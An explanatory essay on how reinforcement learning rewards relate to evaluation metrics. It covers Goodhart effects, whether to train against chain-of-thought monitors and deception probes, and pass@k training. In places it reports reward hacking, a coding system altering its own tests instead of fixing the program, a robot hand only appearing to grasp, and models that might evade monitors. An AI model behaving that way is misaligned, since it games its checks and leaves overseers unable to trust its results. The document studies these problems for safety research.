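# Training rewards and evaluation metrics in reinforcement learning: what to share, what to keep apart, and how Goodhart effects arise

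## Rewards, penalties, evaluation metrics and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Engineers use the method to control robots and vehicles, to play games, and to adjust language models after their initial training on text. Once training ends, people usually judge the system by other numbers, such as success rates or accident counts, often with a pass mark. The people working on every such project have to decide how closely the reward should match these evaluation metrics.

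### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each time step the system is in some *state*, a description of its situation that contains everything relevant to what can happen next. It takes an *action*, moves to the next state and receives a reward. For a cart that carries boxes around a warehouse, the state might include the cart's position, speed and load, and the positions of nearby shelves and people. Its actions are steering and motor commands. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step based on the state, the action and the next state.

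Learning algorithms work on a running total and not on the reward of a single step. From time *t* onwards, that total is the *discounted return*:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time *t*, and the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps after $R_{t+1}$ counts about 37% as much. At $\gamma = 1$, the return is a plain sum, which makes sense for a task that ends. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

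The training reward is usually a sum of several terms. A *penalty* is a negative term that discourages some behaviour, and so changes which policy is best. A *shaping term* is meant to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. A *constraint* is a requirement, separate from this sum, that some measured quantity remain at or below a *threshold*, the value at which a metric turns from pass to fail. A penalty can also have a threshold, below which it is zero.

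### The warehouse cart

The cart example and all its figures are invented. The cart's operators judge a finished policy over 100 evaluation shifts. They want as many deliveries per shift as possible, provided that hard contacts (collisions above a certain force) average at most 25 per shift.

Some shifts are busier than others, so contacts per shift have a standard deviation of 10. The average over 100 shifts varies much less, with a standard error of 10/√100, or 1 contact. The limit applies only to that average, so if counts are roughly normally distributed, a policy with a true average of 20 will exceed 25 contacts in about three shifts out of ten and still pass comfortably.

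### What the designers want, what they measure and what they reward

The operators want goods to move quickly, undamaged, and without frightening the people who work in the aisles. Their evaluation counts deliveries and hard contacts. Their training reward might give 1 point for each delivery and subtract some amount for each contact. People discussing a project easily confuse these three things. Only the first is the aim, while the evaluation metric and the training reward are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for the aim that may also differ from each other.

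Suppose the operators have three policies to choose from, and compare them under three sizes of penalty, with no discounting.

| Policy | Deliveries per shift | Contacts per shift | Reward, penalty 0.2 | Reward, penalty 1 | Reward, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60 | 18 | 56.4 | 42 | 6 |
| Steady | 72 | 24 | 67.2 | 48 | 0 |
| Fast | 80 | 41 | 71.8 | 39 | −43 |

The evaluation ranks the steady policy first because it makes the most deliveries of the policies within the limit. With a penalty of 0.2, the fast policy scores highest but fails the evaluation. With a penalty of 3, the slow policy scores highest and passes, but it makes 12 fewer deliveries a shift than the steady one. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that any function that scores policies also ranks them, and that different functions typically give different rankings. Even a perfect learning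 algorithm would only find the policy ranked highest by the function it was given. The table also doesn't show whether the steady policy's 24 contacts were with steel posts or crates of glassware, a difference that matters a good deal to the operators.

The same three layers exist for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish the mismatch between the reward model and the labels from the mismatch between the labels and what people intend, and their experiments measure only the first. A reward model that predicted every label perfectly would still reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

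### Why they come apart

Training directly on the evaluation metric, even when it is closer to the aim than the training reward, often fails because success is rare. Reinforcement learning can only favour behaviour that has already occurred and scored better than the alternatives. In mountain car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine must first back up one hill to gather enough speed to climb another. It loses a point at every step until it reaches the top, so the reward does not distinguish a good failed attempt from a bad one. Similarly, an untrained warehouse cart rewarded only for completed deliveries may drive more or less at random for many shifts without completing one.

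Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, such as for progress towards the loading bay, but these carry their own risks. A chess program that earns points for captured pieces can learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Adding such rewards, known as shaping, is common in work on autonomous driving, according to *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), and careless shaping can lead a system to exploit shortcuts in the reward instead of doing the task. Gaining training reward in ways that do not serve the designers' aim is usually called *reward hacking*.

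An evaluation can also be too slow or expensive to run throughout training. The cart's evaluation takes 100 shifts, so the operators can run it on a few finished policies but not after every small update. For language models, human judgement is expensive. Gao and colleagues would have needed so many human comparisons to measure small effects reliably that they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. It produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons for training and checking the smaller reward models under study. This made the experiment affordable, but they warn that results from the synthetic setting might not transfer to real ones.

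Some aims can't be measured, however much effort goes into it. No sensor on the cart records whether people feel safe walking past it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, lists the fact that we don't know what we want as one of the main difficulties. *STARC* (2023), a paper on measuring differences between reward functions, makes the milder claim that for many tasks it is extremely difficult to write a reward function by hand that captures the task as intended. Human judges don't remove the problem, because they can only score what they see. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to appear to grasp a ball.

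Another reason is organisational. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* observes that the person who knows the task typically lacks expertise in reinforcement learning. A warehouse manager, for example, can recognise a bad shift but may not know how many points to deduct for a collision.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is a warning that a proxy that tracked an aim well in the past may stop doing so once it is used as a target. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money whose past relationship with incomes looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity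 will tend to collapse" when it is put under pressure "for control purposes". In his later account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it.

The best-known version is more general: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). This is too strong as a universal statement, since many measures remain good measures for a while after becoming targets. It is more useful for a designer to ask how and when a particular measure will fail.

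*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a *Goodhart effect* as what occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus some random error, then whoever picks the highest scores picks partly for merit and partly for luck, and the winner's true value will predictably fall short of its score. In reinforcement learning this happens when a team trains many policies and keeps whichever did best in one short test. For a goal *G* and an independent error *Z*, both normally distributed, and a proxy *M* = *G* + *Z*, Gao and colleagues give the expected true value behind a measured score *m*:

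$$E[G \mid M=m] = E[G] + \big(m - E[G] - E[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The correction can be large, as in the cart example. Suppose the candidate policies' true average contacts are distributed around 25 with a standard deviation of 5, and one candidate records 17 contacts in a single shift. The variance is 25 between candidates and 100 for the noise, so the fraction is 25/125, or 0.2. The best estimate of that candidate's true average is 25 − 0.2 × 8 = 23.4, much closer to the limit than 17. If 17 were its average over 100 shifts, the noise variance would be 1 and the estimate would be 17.3.

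More measurement shrinks this effect, although Manheim and Garrabrant argue that every inexact metric is subject to it to some degree. Under the assumptions of the formula, the effect is fairly benign, because a higher score still means a better policy on average, though by less than the score suggests. The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed. In the simple model of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a very weak effect, but errors with heavier tails than the goal can cause the highest scores to coincide with worse outcomes.

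*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the system into situations unlike those in which anyone checked the proxy. A reward for speed may work well while the cart is slow, because faster carts deliver more, but at some higher speed the cart starts to overshoot the loading bays. Manheim and Garrabrant trace such failures either to a model too simple to hold outside the range of the original data or to a real change of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design tolerance. Because the proxy can fail abruptly, *Embedded Agency* considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart. In language models, if longer answers were always better in the data used to train a reward model, the reward model may score length itself, and optimisation then makes answers much longer than is useful.

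Regressional and extremal effects can both arise just from selecting high scorers among what already exists. *Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention that breaks the link between proxy and goal. Carts that plan their routes well make few emergency stops and also hit few things, so emergency stops look like a good proxy for danger. But penalising the stops may teach a policy not to brake. The stops then disappear and contacts increase, because good planning had kept both numbers low. Manheim and Garrabrant give the simpler example of a teacher who changes test scores, which doesn't improve anyone's learning.

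*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second actor whose goals differ from those of whoever set the metric. The standard example, which may not be historical, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A reinforcement learning counterpart is a coding system with access to its own tests that alters them instead of repairing the program. The cobra model applies even if a neural network in training is not an adversary with plans. It requires only that an incentive ties the actor's goal to the metric, and that the actor can raise the metric through a cause the designers overlooked. A training reward supplies the incentive. Gao and colleagues use the label more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy. In 2022 they judged their models, all from the GPT-3 series, too weak to do so, but cautioned against extrapolating from this to more capable models.

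Different Goodhart mechanisms need different remedies. Running more evaluation shifts will show whether a high score was luck, but it won't help with a policy that has learned to bump into shelves with the one corner of the cart that has no contact sensor.

### The designer's three questions

Before training, the cart's operators have to decide whether the reward should use the evaluation's contact count and its threshold of 25, or a different signal or stricter threshold. Reusing the evaluation's measure keeps training aligned with the test, but it also puts optimisation pressure on the measurement meant to reveal failure.

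They may then find that the metric is poor, for instance because the sensor also registers harmless brushes against a rubber bumper. They would have to decide whether to change the metric partway through, even though earlier results would no longer be comparable with later ones.

The limit could be a penalty in the reward or a constraint on training. It could also apply only at evaluation and in use, as a *runtime limit* on the cart's actions, such as a governor that caps the speed whatever the policy outputs.

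## Deciding which metrics to train on and which to hold back

The cart's operators could penalize hard contacts throughout training, or leave them out of the reward and count them only when evaluating finished policies. AI researchers disagree about the equivalent choice for language models, and much of the disagreement is about how much of a test's reliability to give up for better behaviour.

### Four roles for a metric

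A metric influences the policy most when it is a term in the reward, because the learning algorithm gets a new value at every step, perhaps for millions of steps, and adjusts the policy to improve it. The designers then learn less from the metric. If the contact count is in the reward, a low count after training may mean that the cart avoids obstacles or that it hits them in ways the sensor doesn't register, and the designers can't tell which from the count alone.

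A constraint also exposes the metric to the learning algorithm, but the optimization pressure on the metric eases once the policy is within the limit. If avoiding contacts reduces deliveries, the best policy under a limit of 25 will usually score just below 25, because a more careful policy would make fewer deliveries for no gain. A reading of 24.8 then mostly confirms that the algorithm worked and gives little information about what the sensor missed.

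The team uses a *selection metric* to choose among finished runs, checkpoints (snapshots of the policy saved during a run) or reward designs, but not to update the policy. This choice passes little information from the metric to the policy. Picking one run out of eight conveys at most three bits, since $\log_2 8 = 3$, whereas a reward term supplies a number at each step. The selected candidate's score will still somewhat overstate its quality, for the regressional reasons in the previous section, but the candidates were not trained to do well on the metric.

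A team uses a *held-out metric* only for the final judgement, not for training or selection. Because training and selection have not exploited its flaws, its reading is the most trustworthy, but it does not help improve the policy. If the team fails the held-out test, adjusts the reward and tries again, the test becomes a selection metric.

These roles describe how a team uses a number, so the same contact count could fill any of them. Relabelling the count isn't enough to change its role. If the reward and the final evaluation both use the bumper sensor, the evaluation will miss any contact the sensor can't detect, even with a stricter threshold, and the policy had a chance to exploit those gaps during training.

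### The case for training on what will be judged

If the reward omits contacts, nothing in training pushes them down, and their number depends on what else the reward favours. A reward for deliveries alone would rank the fast policy from the earlier table first, and longer training would not change that. The operators could train many policies and reject those above 25 contacts, but this works only if some runs produce acceptable policies. If every run learns to go fast because speed increases the reward, perhaps none will.

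Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, argues more generally that all model training "involves taking some proxy for desired behavior and applying optimization pressure to it" (quoted in the 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*). On this view, a rule against training on proxies would rule out training altogether, and the useful question is which proxies are safe to use. He also thinks some aims may be easier to specify from a model's internal activity than from its behaviour, such as whether it acted well only because it knew someone was watching.

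Current practice supports the claim that proxies are everywhere. The reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback is a proxy, and so are the grades in *constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic in which a model grades answers against written principles. The essay suggests that even training a model to copy good examples arguably treats resemblance to those examples as a proxy for good behaviour.

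The essay's author finds the results so far encouraging because current language models are helpful and honest in most contexts, but concedes important exceptions, including careless work and reward hacking in longer tasks. There is also some evidence from deployment. OpenAI built evaluations from real incidents involving its own models, and reports that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. This is a company's account of its own product, and a model can improve on an evaluation without training on it directly. Still, it suggests that an evaluation drawn from real failures can be a good guide to what developers should work on.

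### The case for holding metrics back

The opposite view is that training against a test makes the test less reliable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad reasoning produces partly better reasoning and partly bad reasoning that the detector misses. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," he wrote, where interpretability means the ability to tell what a network is doing from its internals.

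Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made this an absolute rule in 2025. He argued that developers may train on a model's final output but never on the techniques they use to inspect how the model arrived at it, because they need those techniques to detect misbehaviour. The alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further and objects even to training on judgements of final outputs. He accepts that such training fixes some problems, but thinks it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, which makes the remaining problems harder to notice and correct.

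The argument holds even if the machine isn't scheming. Suppose the operators train two carts with a penalty on sensor contacts, and one learns to steer well while the other learns to drive with its unsensored corner in front. Both finish with low counts, so an operator can learn almost nothing from a low count about which cart produced it. Before training on the sensor, the same reading would have been good evidence that a cart steered well.

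Holding a metric back is also easier to undo than training on it. A team can add a held-back metric to the reward later if the policies turn out badly. Once the team has trained on a metric, it can make that metric independent of training again only by returning to an earlier checkpoint or starting over.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also quotes the researcher Bronson Schoen, who considers a held-out detector the central issue. Developers who train on a language model's behaviour can still check its *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before an answer. If they doubt the chain of thought, they can examine the network's internal activity. But if they train on the internal activity and the bad signs disappear, they have nothing deeper left to check. Schoen also expects AI companies to use any technique that helps unless someone has already shown that it does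 harm, which he calls an inverted burden of proof.

### What a passed test is worth

The alignment researcher Matt MacDermott quantifies the case for holding metrics back with an example that the essay retells. In the example, a team has many ideas for training a model, and 10% of the resulting runs are good, meaning the model really does what its designers intend. The team also has a test that good runs pass 90% of the time and bad runs fail 90% of the time.

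First suppose that the team keeps the test out of training and rejects every run that fails. Out of 100 runs, 10 are good and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are bad, and 9 of them pass as well. So half of the 18 passing runs are good, compared with a tenth of all runs. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})}$$

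The first fraction on the right is the *base odds*, here 1 to 9. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how many times more often good runs pass than bad ones do, here 0.9/0.1, or 9. Multiplying them gives even odds.

Now suppose that the team adds a penalty for failing the test to the training, and that a small change can make a bad model pass without making it good. Training may then make only that change. In that case, nearly every run passes, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and only 10% of the passing runs are good. This 10% is a guess about what the learning algorithm will do, whereas the earlier 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic.

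Rejecting runs means training more of them, however. Only 18% pass, so the team needs 1/0.18, or about 5.6 runs on average, to get one that does. With three runs, the chance of at least one pass is 45%, and raising it above 90% takes twelve. This may take a week for a small cart in a simulator, but it could be infeasible for a large language model. Even then, the accepted model is as likely to be bad as good.

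A second test would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first one's. Two such tests, each with a ratio of 9, have a combined ratio of 81, and 90% of the runs that pass both are good. The team then needs about 11 runs on average. But if both tests read the same contact sensor, the second may add nothing. The base rate also matters. If only 1% of runs are good and they are just twice as likely to pass as bad ones, rejecting the runs that fail raises the share of good ones to about 2%, which is hardly worth the effort.

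### Training changes the base rate too

MacDermott's comparison assumes that training on the test leaves the share of good runs at 10%, but training sometimes changes that share. A penalty for contacts may teach a cart to steer around things, and a language model trained on honest answers may become more honest. The formula still applies, but training can change both factors on its right-hand side, and their product is what matters.

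Suppose that training on the test raises the share of good runs to 40%, but weakens the test so much that good runs are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones. The odds that a run is good are then 2 to 3 before the test and 4 to 3 after a pass, so about 57% of passing runs are good. That is still better than the 50% from keeping the test out of training. If good and bad runs become equally likely to pass, the share of passing runs that are good falls to 40%.

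| Use of the test | Good runs before the test | Likelihood ratio | Good runs among those that pass | Average runs needed for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject failed runs | 10% | 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Train on it, and training only fools it | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Train on it, and training also improves the model | 40% | 2 | 57% | 1.4 |
| Same improvement, but the test is now useless | 40% | 1 | 40% | 1 |

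The last column assumes that every good run passes the test once the team trains on it. With 40% of runs good, the break-even ratio is 1.5. Below that ratio, a team with an unlimited budget would do better to keep the test out of training. A team that can afford only one run might reasonably prefer the bottom row to the top one, because a 40% chance of a good model is better than an 82% chance of a failed test.

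The ratio can also drop below 1, in which case passing is evidence against a run. For example, a test might count the contacts each cart records. A careful policy still occasionally brushes a shelf and records the contact, while one that hits everything with its blind corner records nothing. Selecting for low counts would favour the worse policy, so the operators would do better to pick one at random.

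This doesn't show that training on the test is better in general, and both the 10% and the 40% are assumptions. The effect also depends on the rest of the reward. If a reckless shortcut earns the cart 10 extra points, a penalty of 1 for failing the test may not change the base rate or the ratio very much. The penalty has more effect when the rest of the reward is about the same whether the cart passes or fails. The result then depends on whether learning to do the task properly is easier than learning to fool the test. A test that a capable model could fool may still steer a weaker one towards good habits early in training, and those habits may last.

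### When the runs have something in common

The calculations so far treat each run as independent, with a known chance of being good. Real runs share a simulator, a code base and a team with particular habits, so a failure in one run is evidence about later runs.

Suppose the operators think their simulator is equally likely to be sound, in which case 20% of runs are good, or to get the floor's friction badly wrong, in which case none are. On average 10% of runs are still good, and if the first run passes, it still has a 50% chance of being good. But if five runs fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has only a 34% chance, because the failures make it more likely that the simulator is wrong and the pass was a fluke. A team that keeps rerunning the same setup until something passes, and then quotes the 50% figure, overstates the chance that the run is good.

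A sensible team would respond to the failures by checking the simulator, and would use each result to decide which ideas to drop. This is often a better use of a good test than blind repetition. But the team is then using the scores to guide its search, and repeated selection can overfit to a test just as training can, though usually more slowly. Most projects fall somewhere between MacDermott's pure case, in which the team draws at random and keeps the first run to pass, and the opposite case, in which the learning algorithm receives the score at every update.

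### Dividing the proxies

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes a compromise in which a team with several proxies for good behaviour trains on some and saves the others for evaluation. The team should choose them so that the two groups miss different kinds of misbehaviour. If the evaluation proxies catch most of the misbehaviour that the training proxies miss, the team has a good chance of noticing a problem before release and trying again.

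One version uses a *probe*, a small classifier used to detect signs of deception, for example, in a network's internal activity. The team trains the model against a fixed probe, then builds a new one for the evaluation. Nanda thinks the new probe would probably still work. He worries more about updating the probe during training, for example every 100 steps, because that seems likely to damage other probes. So a separate detector may be only partly held out, depending on how similar its mistakes are to those of the detector used in the reward.

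Nanda makes the same point in reply to Schoen. "Internals" covers many measurements, and making one kind of probe unreliable may not affect the others. He grants that the whole approach might be fragile, but doesn't want researchers to rule it out before anyone has looked into it.

The experiments the essay gathers suggest that the detector's strength matters a great deal. The research group FAR used a lie detector to help label training data for language models. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. Keeping the model close to an honest starting point also helped. In the table's terms, a strong detector seems to have raised the base rate, and a weak one mostly didn't.

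An Anthropic experiment suggests the same for combinations of detectors. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a deliberately harmful coding task with two monitors, one that saw only the finished code and one that also saw the reasoning. The model couldn't use its reasoning to get better at the task without setting off the second monitor. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, and a more capable model might be able to evade that monitor.

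Kaufmann and colleagues offer a way to predict, before training, what effect grading a chain of thought will have. They divide the reward into a term for the final output and a term for the reasoning, and ask whether the two support each other, are unrelated or conflict. In their experiments, conflicting terms made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The essay's author suggests that, on this account, a reward for readable reasoning may be harmless, while a penalty for reasoning that reveals a reward hack would conflict with the reward the hack earns.

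The essay tentatively favours training with some proxies, perhaps many. It also points out that when a detector finds bad behaviour, the team can penalise it, fix the environment that rewarded it, or drop the affected examples from the training data. If the cart gains time by shoving a rack that weighs nothing in the simulator, giving the rack a realistic weight is better than adding a penalty for shoving.

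*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend adjusting the automated graders that score a model's work to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The graders should not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that it remains available for monitoring. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists "Prevent training on chain-of-thought" among the measures and calls the full set a good list of aspirations, though he doubts that it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system.

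Keeping a signal out of training takes care. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case in which graders accidentally saw the chain of thought during part of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitoring. Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more than once, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. A team can't assume a held-back signal has stayed useful. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes measuring how well monitors can detect misbehaviour both during training and before release.

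### Choosing roles for the cart's metrics

The operators can start by asking what would happen if they left a metric out of the reward. They already have a good idea for contacts, because the policy that makes the most deliveries hits things 41 times a shift. Using contacts only to reject runs after training would work only if some runs produced careful policies anyway, and a reward for deliveries gives little reason to expect that. So contacts belong in training, as a penalty or a constraint.

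The operators then need to know how a policy could lower the count without becoming safer. The bumper sensor has a blind corner, so it can't also provide the final check. Ceiling cameras would see that corner, and their mistakes, such as missing contacts hidden behind tall racks, have little to do with the sensor's. If staff need a full day to review the footage from one shift, that is far too slow for a reward but acceptable for a sample of shifts from one finished policy. The operators can therefore train on the sensor and hold back the footage for the final check.

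Emergency stops are easy to count, but penalizing them might teach the cart not to brake, as the previous section described. The operators can reduce that risk by leaving emergency stops out of the reward and using them to choose between policies that otherwise perform similarly.

The last consideration is how many training runs they can discard. If training takes an afternoon, they can keep more metrics out of the reward and reject policies freely. If it takes a month, they will have to put more of what they care about into the reward and accept weaker evidence at the end. Either way, they should decide in advance what they will do if the footage shows 40 contacts in a shift where the sensor recorded 20. They will want to fix the sensor and train again, and after that the footage will no longer be a held-out metric. It would help to have another metric in reserve, such as the warehouse's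 records of damaged goods, if nobody has used them to choose a policy yet.

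## Matching the reward to the way the model is scored

After choosing a metric to train on, a team still has to decide whether the reward should copy the evaluation's scoring rule. For example, a language model might earn 1 point in training for each correct answer to a maths problem, while the evaluation checks correctness in the same way but allows eight attempts at each problem or deducts points for wrong answers.

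As in the example of the cart's slow, steady and fast policies, a difference between the reward and the metric matters only if it changes how policies rank. Allowing repeated attempts can change the ranking, as can allowing the answer "I don't know", and both cases are simple enough to work through in full.

### Scoring by the best of several attempts

Tests of programming and mathematics often allow a model several attempts at a problem and count it as solved if any of them is correct. This makes sense when an automatic check is available, because a user can run the check on every attempt and keep one that passes. Suppose the model solves a given prompt with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

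$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The benchmark score is the average of this over all prompts, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, illustrate the mismatch with two policies. Policy A has an average reward of 6 and policy B an average of 5, so ordinary training favors A. But the expected best of two attempts is 6 for A and 7.5 for B, so B is the better choice for anyone who can compare both attempts and keep the better one. These figures would arise if A always scored 6 and B scored 0 or 10 with equal probability, since B would then have a three in four chance of scoring at least one 10 in two attempts.

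When answers are either right or wrong, this conflict can occur only across prompts, because on a single prompt anything that increases $p$ also increases pass@k. On a test with two prompts, one model might always solve the first and solve the second 10% of the time, while another solves each half the time. The first model has higher accuracy, 55% against 50%, but its pass@4 is only 67%, against 94% for the second model.

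### How pass@k changes the training signal

Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning, estimate which small change to the network's parameters $\theta$ would most increase the objective. For a single prompt, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\big[1-(1-p_\theta)^k\big] = k(1-p_\theta)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta$$

The last factor is the gradient for ordinary accuracy. Training for pass@k therefore keeps the direction of each prompt's gradient and changes only its size. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, point out that $(1-p)^{k-1}$ is the probability that the other $k-1$ attempts all fail, which is the only case where a correct attempt affects the score.

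With $k=4$, the weight is 2.9 for a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time and 0.03 for one that it solves 80% of the time, a ratio of about 90. This ratio grows with $k$. The weight drops below 1, its value in ordinary training, once $p$ exceeds about 0.37. Zhang and colleagues note that a model that solves a prompt half the time has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing ten times in a row, so improving it further on that prompt would add almost nothing to pass@10.

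The weight can't help with a prompt the model never solves during training. If the model solves a prompt once in a thousand attempts on average, a batch of 16 attempts contains a correct one less than 2% of the time.

### What happens without matching

Most reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards each attempt separately, and so trains for pass@1. This can leave a model worse than it was before training if the evaluation allows enough attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces the failure to problems that the original model occasionally solves. Training samples only a few answers per problem, so the sample may never include the rare correct one, and the model can lose that solution before it is reinforced.

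*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a similar result in a simplified setting where training only shifts probability between strategies that many prompts share. Once the strategies specialize in different prompts, every update that improves pass@1 must lower the success rate on some prompt. If the losses reach the hardest prompts, the original model outperforms the trained one when both get enough attempts.

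The original model may overtake the trained one only at a larger number of attempts than anyone cares about. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model given ordinary GRPO training beat the original at every number of attempts tested, up to 32. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The trained model's lead shrank from 23 points at one attempt to 7 points at 32, so the original may well overtake it with more attempts. The result comes from a single training run.

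### Training on pass@k

The simplest way to train on pass@k is to sample many answers to a prompt, split them into groups of $k$, and give every answer the reward of the best one in its group. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) starts from this method. The method's weakness is that a wrong answer gets credit for sharing a group with a correct one, which Zhang and colleagues call "hitchhiking". In their maths experiments, the method did worse as $k$ increased from 2 to 8.

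Newer methods remove some of the luck by averaging over every group that the sample could have formed. If $c$ of $n$ answers are correct, the share of possible groups with at least one correct answer is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For two correct answers out of eight and groups of four, this is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79, which is an unbiased estimate of pass@4. Putting the observed success rate of 0.25 into the earlier formula gives 0.68, and this method's estimates are too low on average. The same counting also gives the credit for each answer without forming groups. Chen and colleagues found that calculating credit this way made training steadier than drawing groups at random.

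In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) tested what happens when the $k$ in training differs from the $k$ in evaluation. They trained Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on one set of programming problems and tested it on another. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Trained for | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 |
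|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 37.7 | 42.0 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| Pass@2 | 36.8 | 46.6 | 52.7 | 59.7 |
| Pass@4 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 57.1 | 63.6 |
| Pass@8 | 35.8 | 44.4 | 55.1 | 65.6 |

The best result in each column comes from the model trained for that number of attempts. Training for pass@8 instead of pass@1 raised pass@8 by 10.5 points and lowered pass@1 by 2 points. Across the paper's main maths and programming tests with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the gain on pass@8 ranged from 3.6 to 10.5 points and the loss on pass@1 from 1.6 to 3.8. Zhang and colleagues also found that models tended to do best when $k$ was the same in training and evaluation.

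More recent work has mostly improved the estimate of the gradient. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) subtract a better baseline from each answer's credit, so that the credits in a batch always sum to zero. This improved average pass@256 on five maths benchmarks over Walder and Karkhanis's method, by 5.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 2.4% for a smaller Llama model. They trained with $k=2$, so a small $k$ in training can help even when the evaluation allows hundreds of attempts. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive when the evaluation allowed only a few attempts.

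### When a mismatched reward works better

The evaluation metric itself is sometimes the best reward, but it did badly when Walder and Karkhanis tried it on puzzles that were hard for their models. The puzzles came from an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Training Gemma 2 for pass@1 stalled, with a pass@1 of 2% on the test puzzles, while training it for pass@8 gave a pass@1 of 27%. The models trained for pass@8 had solved 84% of the training puzzles at least once, against 12% for those trained for pass@1, which suggests that the pass@8 reward helped mainly by keeping the model trying different things.

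A team that cares only about pass@1 might still use pass@k early in training. Walder and Karkhanis tried this on maths problems, training for pass@8 for the first 1,500 steps and for pass@1 after that. The resulting model did as well on single attempts as one trained for pass@1 throughout, and did better when the evaluation allowed more than one attempt.

Chen and colleagues report a larger effect on logic puzzles. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 12.9% accuracy after training for pass@1, 17.9% after training for pass@k, and 30.8% after pass@k training followed by pass@1 training. Much of the last gain came from one category of puzzle, where accuracy rose from 14% to 97%. A 32-billion-parameter model gained far less from the two-stage method, reaching 46.8% compared with 45.2% for pass@1 training alone. Perhaps the larger model already found enough correct solutions without pass@k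 training.

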